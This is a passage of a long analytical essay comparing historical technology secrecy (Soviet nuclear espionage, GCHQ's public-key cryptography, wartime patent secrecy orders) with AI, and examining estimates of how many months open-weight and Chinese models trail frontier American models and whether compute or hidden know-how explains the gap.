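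Secrecy also attracted attention and revealed some of the progress in nuclear research. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading American, British and German experts on nuclear fission had all stopped publishing, according to *How the First Five Nuclear Powers Built Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs*, a Substack history by yawboadu. He concluded that they were working on a weapon.

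Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a book about how it had made the bomb. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, wrote it, and President Truman approved its release, according to Restricted Data's *Smyth Report chemical weapon coverup* (2017), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy. Some officials thought that citizens of a democracy ought to know about the bomb. They also expected the Soviets to learn most of the contents anyway. And because journalists were investigating and tens of thousands of former employees were free to talk, they wanted to make clear what people could and could not discuss.

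Groves allowed the Smyth Report to give the broad outline, such as which ways of making bomb material had worked, but held back technical details. Restricted Data notes that critics at the time thought the outline needed more protection than the details, because anyone who followed it would work out the details. The historian Michael Gordin thinks the critics were mostly right. Soviet planners used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers new to the field.

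The American editors cut a sentence from the second edition that revealed that by-products of fission had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from working. The Russian translation mainly follows the second edition but includes that sentence word for word. The translators had evidently compared the two editions, so the cut may have drawn their attention to the sentence.

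### What the spies added

An atomic bomb needs a critical mass of uranium-235 or plutonium, enough to sustain a chain reaction. The simplest design, which the Americans used at Hiroshima, fires one piece of uranium into another. The Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, a method called implosion. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so squeezing plutonium to 2.5 times its normal density cuts the amount needed to about a sixth.

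The Soviet Union needed implosion more than the Americans did. The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of good uranium ore, and extracting enough uranium-235 from poor ore would have been slow and expensive. Poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, but plutonium doesn't work in the simple design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and a second spy each gave Moscow the implosion design. With two sources, Soviet intelligence could be fairly sure that the FBI had not planted a fake. This mattered to the scientists, who had reason to expect execution if their first test failed.

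Spies delivered about 10,000 pages, including plans for the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and data on a Canadian reactor. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees were spies.

On 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test, the Soviet Union exploded a copy of the American plutonium bomb. David Holloway, whose history of the Soviet programme is probably the most thorough in English, estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence. If he is right, spying saved them two or three years out of six or seven. Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything the spies sent, though he accepts that the intelligence removed a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems right, but Holloway's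 figure is still an expert's guess.

Two years may have been enough to affect Stalin's decision on Korea. He refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought his new bomb would keep the Americans out. If Holloway is right, Stalin would have had no bomb in 1950 without the spies. Spying also damaged trust. The exposure of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who spied for the Soviets, may have reduced the chance in 1946 of putting nuclear weapons under international control.

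### Cutting off an ally

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended Britain's access to American work (Dennis, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, in the CIA's journal). In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested one on 3 October 1952. The restriction probably slowed Britain, but it left the United States with an ally that had its own weapons programme.

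The Act was not the only cause. In December 1945, before Congress passed the Act, British ministers had already approved a reactor to make plutonium, and they might have wanted a British bomb even with full access to American research. By the time the two countries resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958, Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

Britain could respond this way because it had people who had helped build the original. Most of the countries that lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026 have nobody with comparable experience of frontier AI.

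### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear weapon, gets part of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. In the modern two-stage design, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam came up with this design in the United States in 1951. The five oldest nuclear powers have all tested it:

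| State | First atomic test | First successful two-stage test | Time behind the United States | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | – | Own invention |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 3 years | Own research, with spies' reports on earlier American designs |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years | Own research, before American help resumed |
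| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 14½ years | Own research, after Soviet help with its atomic programme had ended |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | Nearly 16 years | Own research, with a reported British hint |

India and North Korea have also announced thermonuclear tests, in 1998 and 2017, though many outside experts doubt India's.

The Soviet lag depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. In August 1953, nine months after the first American test, the Soviet Union exploded the Sloika, a 400-kiloton bomb with layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) explain in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that American experts have usually refused to call it a true hydrogen bomb, because the design limited how powerful it could be. But an aircraft could carry it, whereas the American device of 1952 weighed about 80 tons and was no use as a weapon. The Soviet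 Union was three years behind in the best design, but arguably ahead for a time in usable weapons.

How the Soviet Union reached the two-stage design is still uncertain. Fuchs last had contact with the American hydrogen bomb programme in 1946, five years before Teller and Ulam's breakthrough. He gave Moscow detailed accounts of an earlier design that did not work. The physicist Hans Bethe thought this information was useless at best and might have misled the Soviets, who did spend time on a similar design. Teller thought it was more valuable, because Fuchs had also worked on an early scheme for compressing fuel with radiation. Wellerstein and Geist suspect that work on the Sloika led Soviet designers to the two-stage design. *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (Physics Today, 2008) covers a book that claims another Los Alamos spy passed on the idea, but historians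 called the evidence sketchy.

If no spy gave the Soviet Union the design of the hydrogen bomb, the Americans kept that secret well and led by three years, compared with four for the atomic bomb, whose design leaked. This does not show that leaks were harmless, because the Soviet Union could do much more through its own research by 1951, when it had the reactors, bomb material and experienced designers it had lacked in 1945.

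Countries that knew a hydrogen bomb was possible still took very different amounts of time to build one. China went from its first atomic test to a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 32 months, while France took eight and a half years, longer than the United States had taken. Participants in the French program have said that a hint from a British scientist in 1967 confirmed which of their ideas was right.

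### The same idea twice

A state can also lose a secret when someone outside has the same idea. For centuries, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, proved that this was unnecessary. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the question came to him in bed one night and that the proof took only a few minutes.

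Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and sends the product, *N*, openly. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *N*, divides the result by *N* and sends back the remainder. The receiver, who knows the two primes, can easily recover the message. An eavesdropper sees *N* but not the primes, and working them out from a large *N* is extremely hard.

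GCHQ kept all this secret. Within a few years, researchers at American universities published the same ideas, now called public-key cryptography:

| Idea | Secret GCHQ paper | Open paper | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded messages without a shared secret | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Encryption using the product of two primes (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
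| A simple way to agree on a key in public | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap is misleadingly short, because Malcolm Williamson had thought of the method well before he wrote it up for GCHQ.

According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the US National Security Agency's history centre, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who published the first and third of these ideas, did not know about the British work. Nothing had leaked to them. GCHQ also misjudged how close they were. In July 1976, after reading their first paper, Ellis wrote in a classified report that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make the scheme work. They found a way about a month later. In October an NSA official wrote a memo headed "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

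The British lead seems to have brought few benefits. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ discovered the mathematics of public-key cryptography without understanding its importance. Armies already had a chain of command for handing out keys, so the method did not solve an urgent problem for them. Civilians needed to communicate securely with strangers, and the method now protects shopping and banking on the internet. Diffie and Hellman also thought of digital signatures, which, according to Schneier, had not occurred to the British. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, although Diffie and Hellman had published the idea 21 years earlier.

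### Skill that is hard to write down

Cocks's method fits on a page, so a mathematician who reads it has almost everything needed to use it. Other technologies depend more on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that nuclear weapons depend on it so much that people would have to reinvent the bomb if one generation of designers failed to train the next.

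The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* points out that Soviet scientists had a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb, as well as Stalin's full support. They still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although it had scientists who had worked on the original.

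These comparisons overstate the role of skill. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The Livermore laboratory in the United States, which opened in 1952, is a fairer test. Its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two bombs fizzled, and one did not destroy the tower it stood on. Inexperience was probably not the only reason, because the designers had deliberately tried new materials and techniques.

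Dennis gives other examples. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to hire someone from the Berkeley group that invented it, even though the group had published many papers. China reportedly supplied Pakistan with bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, but Dennis thinks this barely sped up Pakistan's programme. Turning an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer takes about ten years, and the United States had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

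But a team can get a long way without such people. In the 1960s, Livermore ran the Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). The lab asked young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified material, and they succeeded. They did not have to produce plutonium or build the bomb, the steps that require much of the tacit skill.

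Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower, more expensive and more likely to fail at first, but seldom stops it. The need for such knowledge can also disappear. When the chemical method for copying DNA was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

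Rising states have often seemed to have an advantage because they can copy technology that others paid to develop. Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), argue that copying has become much harder because weapons are now far more complex. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, the most advanced warship of its day. A century later, China was still struggling to match American stealth fighters, despite cyber espionage and a global market in components. Gilli and Gilli write in *War on the Rocks* that much of the necessary know-how is tacit, and "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", as the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors put it.

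Export controls and patents may also explain part of the delay, alongside complexity. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) says they make it harder for China to get the industrial equipment it needs. If they account for much of the delay, modern weapons may be easier to copy than Gilli and Gilli suppose, once a country gets round the restrictions. Two cases a hundred years apart cannot settle how much each factor matters. A slow follower may also catch up. The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an opinion piece, argues that China has now caught up with the West or even overtaken it.

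### The wartime patent orders

Historians of the atomic bomb have to guess what would have happened without secrecy. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) estimates the effects of secrecy statistically, which was possible because the US Patent Office imposed it on thousands of inventions and then lifted it from nearly all of them at once.

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Inventors who disobeyed could lose their patent rights and, from 1941, could also be fined and imprisoned for up to two years. The office issued about 11,200 such orders during the war, or one for every 25 applications. They covered many technologies, including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Nearly all the orders still in force ended on 30 November 1945, apart from those on nuclear inventions. Gross found records of 8,475 secret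 applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret for longer.

Officials had chosen the important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing them with public ones would have been misleading. He therefore compared early secret inventions with late ones. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. He measured how often later patents cited each group, relative to public patents of the same type and year. If secrecy makes an invention less influential, the early secret patents should have fewer citations by this measure than the late ones.

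Among inventors who were not working for the government's wartime research office, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference was clearest in citing patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and then faded. Gross infers that the United States lost a generation of follow-up inventions to secrecy, but that people did not forget the original ones. He found no such effect for the research office's own contractors, who could ask permission to share a secret invention with people who needed it.

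Firms with a high share of secret patent applications were also more likely to stop patenting in the same field. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and those without a government contract. Hardly any of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues of DuPont, the largest American chemical company.

To test whether the orders kept inventions hidden, Gross traced 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. Use of the words from secret patents jumped in 1945, both in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. This suggests that the orders had kept the inventions from the public. It does not show that the orders kept them from Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union, whose spies had sources other than American books.

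Gross's study is therefore better evidence of how secrecy harms the country that imposes it than of how much it delays a rival. An AI company that hides a training method from a Chinese competitor usually hides it from American competitors too, and loses any improvements they would have published.

### How AI compares

How well a technology can be kept secret depends partly on whether a rival can copy the finished product as a file, whether it needs scarce materials, and how much of the skill is tacit. Frontier AI has an unusual combination of these features:

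| Technology | What can a rival copy as a file? | Scarce materials or equipment | Tacit skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | The design | Enriched uranium or plutonium | A lot |
| Public-key cryptography | The whole method | None | Little |
| Stealth fighter | The design | An advanced aircraft industry | A lot |
| Frontier AI | The finished model | Advanced chips | Some to train a model, little to run one |

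Soviet spies could steal only a description of the atomic bomb, which Soviet engineers then had to build. A thief who steals an AI model's weights has the product itself, including the results of skills that its developers may be unable to explain. The thief can use the model without knowing how to make it, just as people can use a DNA-copying machine they could never have invented. But the thief still does not know how to train a better model, and would have to steal again or learn how.

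Chips are scarce now, as good uranium ore was in the 1940s, but better methods can partly make up for a shortage of materials. The implosion design helped the Soviet Union get around Western control of uranium because it made plutonium usable in a bomb. An algorithmic secret could similarly help a Chinese developer that is short of chips. Controls on materials and secrecy about methods therefore support each other, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues, and a leader that has only one of them has less protection than it may think.

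**The skill.** The same study examines whether AI progress comes mainly from new ideas or from scaling up known methods. If it comes from ideas, a spy can steal a great deal in a few pages. If it comes from scale, a follower mostly needs chips and money, plus the practical tricks that make large training runs work. Some of those tricks could be written down in a long technical document, but good judgment about which research to try could not. According to the study, one way to transfer that judgment would be to move researchers to the follower. AI may eventually weaken this barrier, because a model that is good at AI research contains some of its developers' skill, and anyone who has the weights can copy it.

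### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Pruet and colleagues think the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to AI, because several powerful technologies arrived together and forced governments to rethink their security. But nuclear weapons differ from AI in several ways that make them a poor guide to how fast capabilities spread.

The copied Soviet bomb of 1949 was four years out of date, but it could still destroy a city, and Stalin thought it would deter the United States. A stolen AI model loses its value as newer ones appear, so a single theft is worth less to a follower. On the other hand, the leader in AI won't get a monopoly as long as the one the United States had from 1945 to 1949 unless its lead becomes much longer than it is now.

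Chinese AI companies also start from a stronger position than the Soviet Union did in 1945. The Soviet Union then had good physicists but no industry for making bomb material, which accounts for much of its four-year lag. The Chinese companies already have data centres, experienced engineers and models of their own, so they can use a leaked method after one training run, without building a new industry. They are more like the Soviet designers of 1951, or the university cryptographers who needed only the idea.

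Nuclear tests are also hard to hide. American scientists collected fallout from the Soviet test of August 1953 and within about a month had worked out which materials the bomb contained and that it was not a two-stage weapon. A company that uses a new AI model only internally leaves no such evidence. Governments may therefore know less about who is ahead in AI than they did about the bomb, even though AI methods spread faster.

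## How far behind followers are

In 2026, analysts' estimates of followers' lag behind the leaders ranged from about two to ten months. Under Amodei's rule, the United States could hardly slow down if the low estimates are right, but could pause for most of a year if the high ones are.

### Calculating a lag

A follower's lag is the time since a leader's model first scored at least as high as the follower's. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on the index. Among closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was the first to reach that score, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days.

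By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind, although nobody had changed it. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. Rankings change quickly for the same reason. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. An estimate from the week of a big Chinese release will therefore make China look closer to the frontier than it usually is, and an average over several months is more reliable.

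Raschka also looked at Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, which scores 323. Claude Fable 5 reached that level on 9 June, so on 3 December Ergo was 177 days behind, or about six months. That put China's best open-weight model about three months ahead of America's.

The leader also improves in jumps, so the measured lag depends on which leading model you count from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is more than eight months if counted from GPT-5 and five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro.

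### The main estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a wide 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach that score. The lag varied a lot over time. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a few weeks.

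Epoch AI's next estimate, in May 2026, was four months. This time, for each day of the year, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and measured how far back it had to go to find a leading model that was not significantly better. The test was generous to followers. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Requiring it to have the higher score outright would raise the average lag to six months. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that followers were falling further behind, because the method had changed and four months is well inside the earlier margin of error.

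Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government does its own tests. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 with a method from school examinations, in which each model is a student and each task a question. A model of ability *A* solves a task of difficulty *D* with probability

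1 / (1 + exp(*D* − *A*)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1260. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. The American model most like DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

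CAISI has a stake in the result, since its duties include securing American leadership in AI. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

Several groups have measured the lag in cybersecurity separately. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, Barry finds that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, matches the scores closed models reached six to seven months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI mostly tested narrow skills, and the lag was somewhat longer on long attacks against simulated networks. Lyptus Research, a safety research group, estimated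 a lag of 5.7 months by comparing how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks each model can do, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their software before anyone can download a model that is equally good at attacking it. They may have less time than that, since a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. In an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 per attack.

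### One model, several lags

Analysts disagree even about the same model. An online chart by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses a different Artificial Analysis index from Raschka's, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeats the examination method on a newer model. With AISI's results and DeepSeek's own, they give these lags at release:

| Model | Tests | American models it resembles | Lag |
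|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own selection | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| | AISI, narrow cybersecurity skills | Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 to 8½ months |
| | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
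| | AISI and CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

**Training for the test** probably explains much of this. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark and train a model on similar ones. The questions may also end up in the training data by accident. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent on one public mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

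A wider comparison, across 17 benchmarks, supports the same conclusion. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50 or 55 per cent, and an open-weight model doing so. For the scores that open-weight models had passed most recently by mid-2026, the lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy can do worse than the original. Some American developers have also had partial access to supposedly private questions, which would let closed models reach a given score too early and make the lag look longer. The CAISI result is harder to dismiss, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model itself. If developers also train for the general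 style of a benchmark, the lag on real work could be longer than either figure.

**An index averages many skills**, and a follower can match the leaders in one and be far behind in another. In July 2026 Kimi K3 beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building web pages, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). That month UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 made progress on some but never gained full control, while the best American models gained it in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. These results were preliminary and used few tests, but gaps that wide are unlikely to be due to chance.

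The choice of tests also changes over time. On 1 September 2026 the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' main index, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. By late November the best Chinese model was 18 points behind, at 47 to 65. Part of the change came from better American models, but *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also in Tom's Hardware, explains that Artificial Analysis had altered the index too, and that the Chinese models did worse on the added tests. The same article suggests a lag of up to nine months, but this is a forecast of what chip controls and measures against distillation might do. Raschka's figure of three months comes from an index that keeps one scale over time.

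### Months, points and percentages

How far a follower's capabilities are behind the leader's newest model depends on both the follower's lag in time and how fast the leader has been improving. On the ECI, the best open-weight models were an average of eight points behind the best closed ones in the first five months of 2026. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points was about seven months of progress. That is close to the six-month lag under Epoch AI's strict rule and well above the four-month lag under its generous one.

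If the leader speeds up, a lag of the same length means a larger gap in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Progress may have sped up again since then. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scored 159 in Epoch AI's May data, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November. That 15-point rise took under seven months and would have taken more than a year at the old rate. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind, a shorter lag than that of earlier Chinese models, but added that "the months are denser now".

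Percentages can mislead even more. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that Chinese models trailed by 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The figure comes from one public benchmark, LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4. Converting that gap into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. Scores also bunch together near the top of an easy test. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests but 33 points behind on a test of abstract reasoning.

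### Who counts as a follower

In 2024, the open-weight model that matched the frontier was Meta's, so it was badly wrong to treat open-weight models as Chinese and closed models as American, as many headlines do. Meta's success partly explains why Epoch AI found a lag of about three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones, although the two studies also cover different periods. Since 2024, the best open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so comparing open with closed models has become more like comparing Chinese with American ones. The two comparisons still differ because Alibaba doesn't release the weights of some models, such as Qwen3-Max, and Amazon releases the weights of Ergo.

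The lag also depends on the follower's equipment. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 specialised chips for running it. In September 2026, the best open-weight model that fits on a single chip was 23 points below the top model on Artificial Analysis' index. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year. A government with data centres is therefore a few months behind, while a criminal with one computer may be closer to a year behind, unless he rents the hardware he needs.

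### Models that outsiders cannot test

The largest uncertainty comes from models that companies have built but not released. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it almost four months later, in April 2025. Measuring from the release instead of the announcement makes followers look almost four months closer than they were. Even the announcement date understates the gap, because OpenAI must have had the model for some time before then.

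The true lag is

measured lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how long it had Claude Fable 5.1 before releasing it. If Anthropic had it for four months, and Moonshot had Kimi K3.1 Pro for two weeks before publishing the weights, then Moonshot was about five and a half months behind, rather than the two months between the releases.

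Models available to only a few outsiders cause a similar problem. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, and found that it showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. An analyst who waited for a public model of the same ability would have dated that jump too late.

Followers hold models back too. In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to improve its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. These delays are short, and Chinese firms that win customers through openness have good reason to release early. The Chinese state might keep a better model to itself. Public tests cannot rule this out, but China's shortage of chips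 makes a large hidden lead unlikely.

Which lag matters depends on the decision. Someone defending a hospital's computers needs to know when attackers will be able to download a model with a certain ability, which can be estimated fairly well from the lag between released models. A government deciding how far its companies can slow down needs to know the lag between the companies' best internal models, because those models help build the next generation. Only the companies, and any evaluators they let in, can measure that lag.

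### What the trend says about secrecy

American developers began to publish much less about their best models around 2023, and Epoch AI's data reflect the change. Epoch AI gives the training compute of GPT-3, from 2020, with confidence, but marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative and has no figure for many later American models. The lag has still stayed in months, when it should have grown to years if hiding methods were enough to leave followers far behind. Even the most pessimistic long-run estimate, in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, is that open-weight models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

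It is hard to tell whether the lag has been growing or shrinking within that range. In yaroslavvb's chart, it peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. On the 17 benchmarks, it was smallest around DeepSeek R1, in January 2025, and has grown since. DeepSeek released the two models only 25 days apart, but R1 was one of the first open-weight models to reason at length before answering, and a trend that starts just before its release looks very different from one that starts just after.

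Extrapolating from trends is also a poor way to forecast the gap. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calculated in September 2026 that the length of tasks open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would catch up in about a year. Within three months, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and the gap on the main indexes had widened.

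Still, followers have not overtaken the leaders. They have sometimes led on individual tests, and Llama 3.1 briefly tied for first on the ECI, but no Chinese model has led that index since 2023.

None of this shows how much secrecy contributed to the lag, because nobody knows what the lag would have been if American companies had gone on publishing. Secrecy can have a large effect even if the lag stays steady. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, the gap stops changing once the follower's own research and what it learns from the leader together let it advance as fast as the leader. Suppose the follower's own research runs at a fifth of the leader's speed, and diffusion from the leader supplies the other four-fifths. If greater secrecy then halves the rate of diffusion, the gap will eventually double. But if the follower's own research meanwhile rises to three-fifths of the leader's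 speed, the gap will stay the same, whereas without the added secrecy it would eventually have halved.

Chinese developers had far more money, staff and experience in 2026 than in 2023, which should have shortened their lag if nothing else had changed.

The effect of secrecy is just as easy to overestimate. The American chip restrictions began only months before American companies became more secretive, so the restrictions, rather than secrecy, may have kept Chinese developers from taking the lead. Isolating the effect of hidden methods would first require estimating how far ahead the American companies would be from their chips alone.

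## Whether compute or hidden know-how keeps leaders ahead

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, but the measured lag is roughly half as long. The compute advantage therefore seems more than enough to explain the American lead, and Chinese firms seem to be narrowing the gap by following American work.

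A simple calculation gives almost the same answer. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Suppose a leader's compute grows fourfold a year, and better methods triple what it gets out of each chip every year. Its effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) then grows twelvefold a year, and a 16-fold advantage amounts to a lead of 13.4 months. A secret method that tripled efficiency would give a lead of about five months.

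A few leaks could end a lead that rests mostly on know-how. If the lead rests mostly on compute, a follower that learned every secret would still be behind, so hiding methods does little to protect it.

### A test for "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two statistically. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

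ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(*c*) + δ + ν + ε

- **The left side** is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, where *y* is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. Using odds keeps predicted scores between 0 and 100 per cent.
- **β₀** is a constant.
- **β log₁₀(*c*)** is the effect of training compute, *c*, which the study calculates as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens of training text.
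- **δ** is shared progress, which is the same for all models released in the same period. The study has three periods.
- **ν** is the developer's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce".
- **ε** is whatever remains, and is specific to the individual model.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69. Dividing another effect by β gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. Shared progress added 0.69 by the last period, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) as one in late 2024 to reach the same score.

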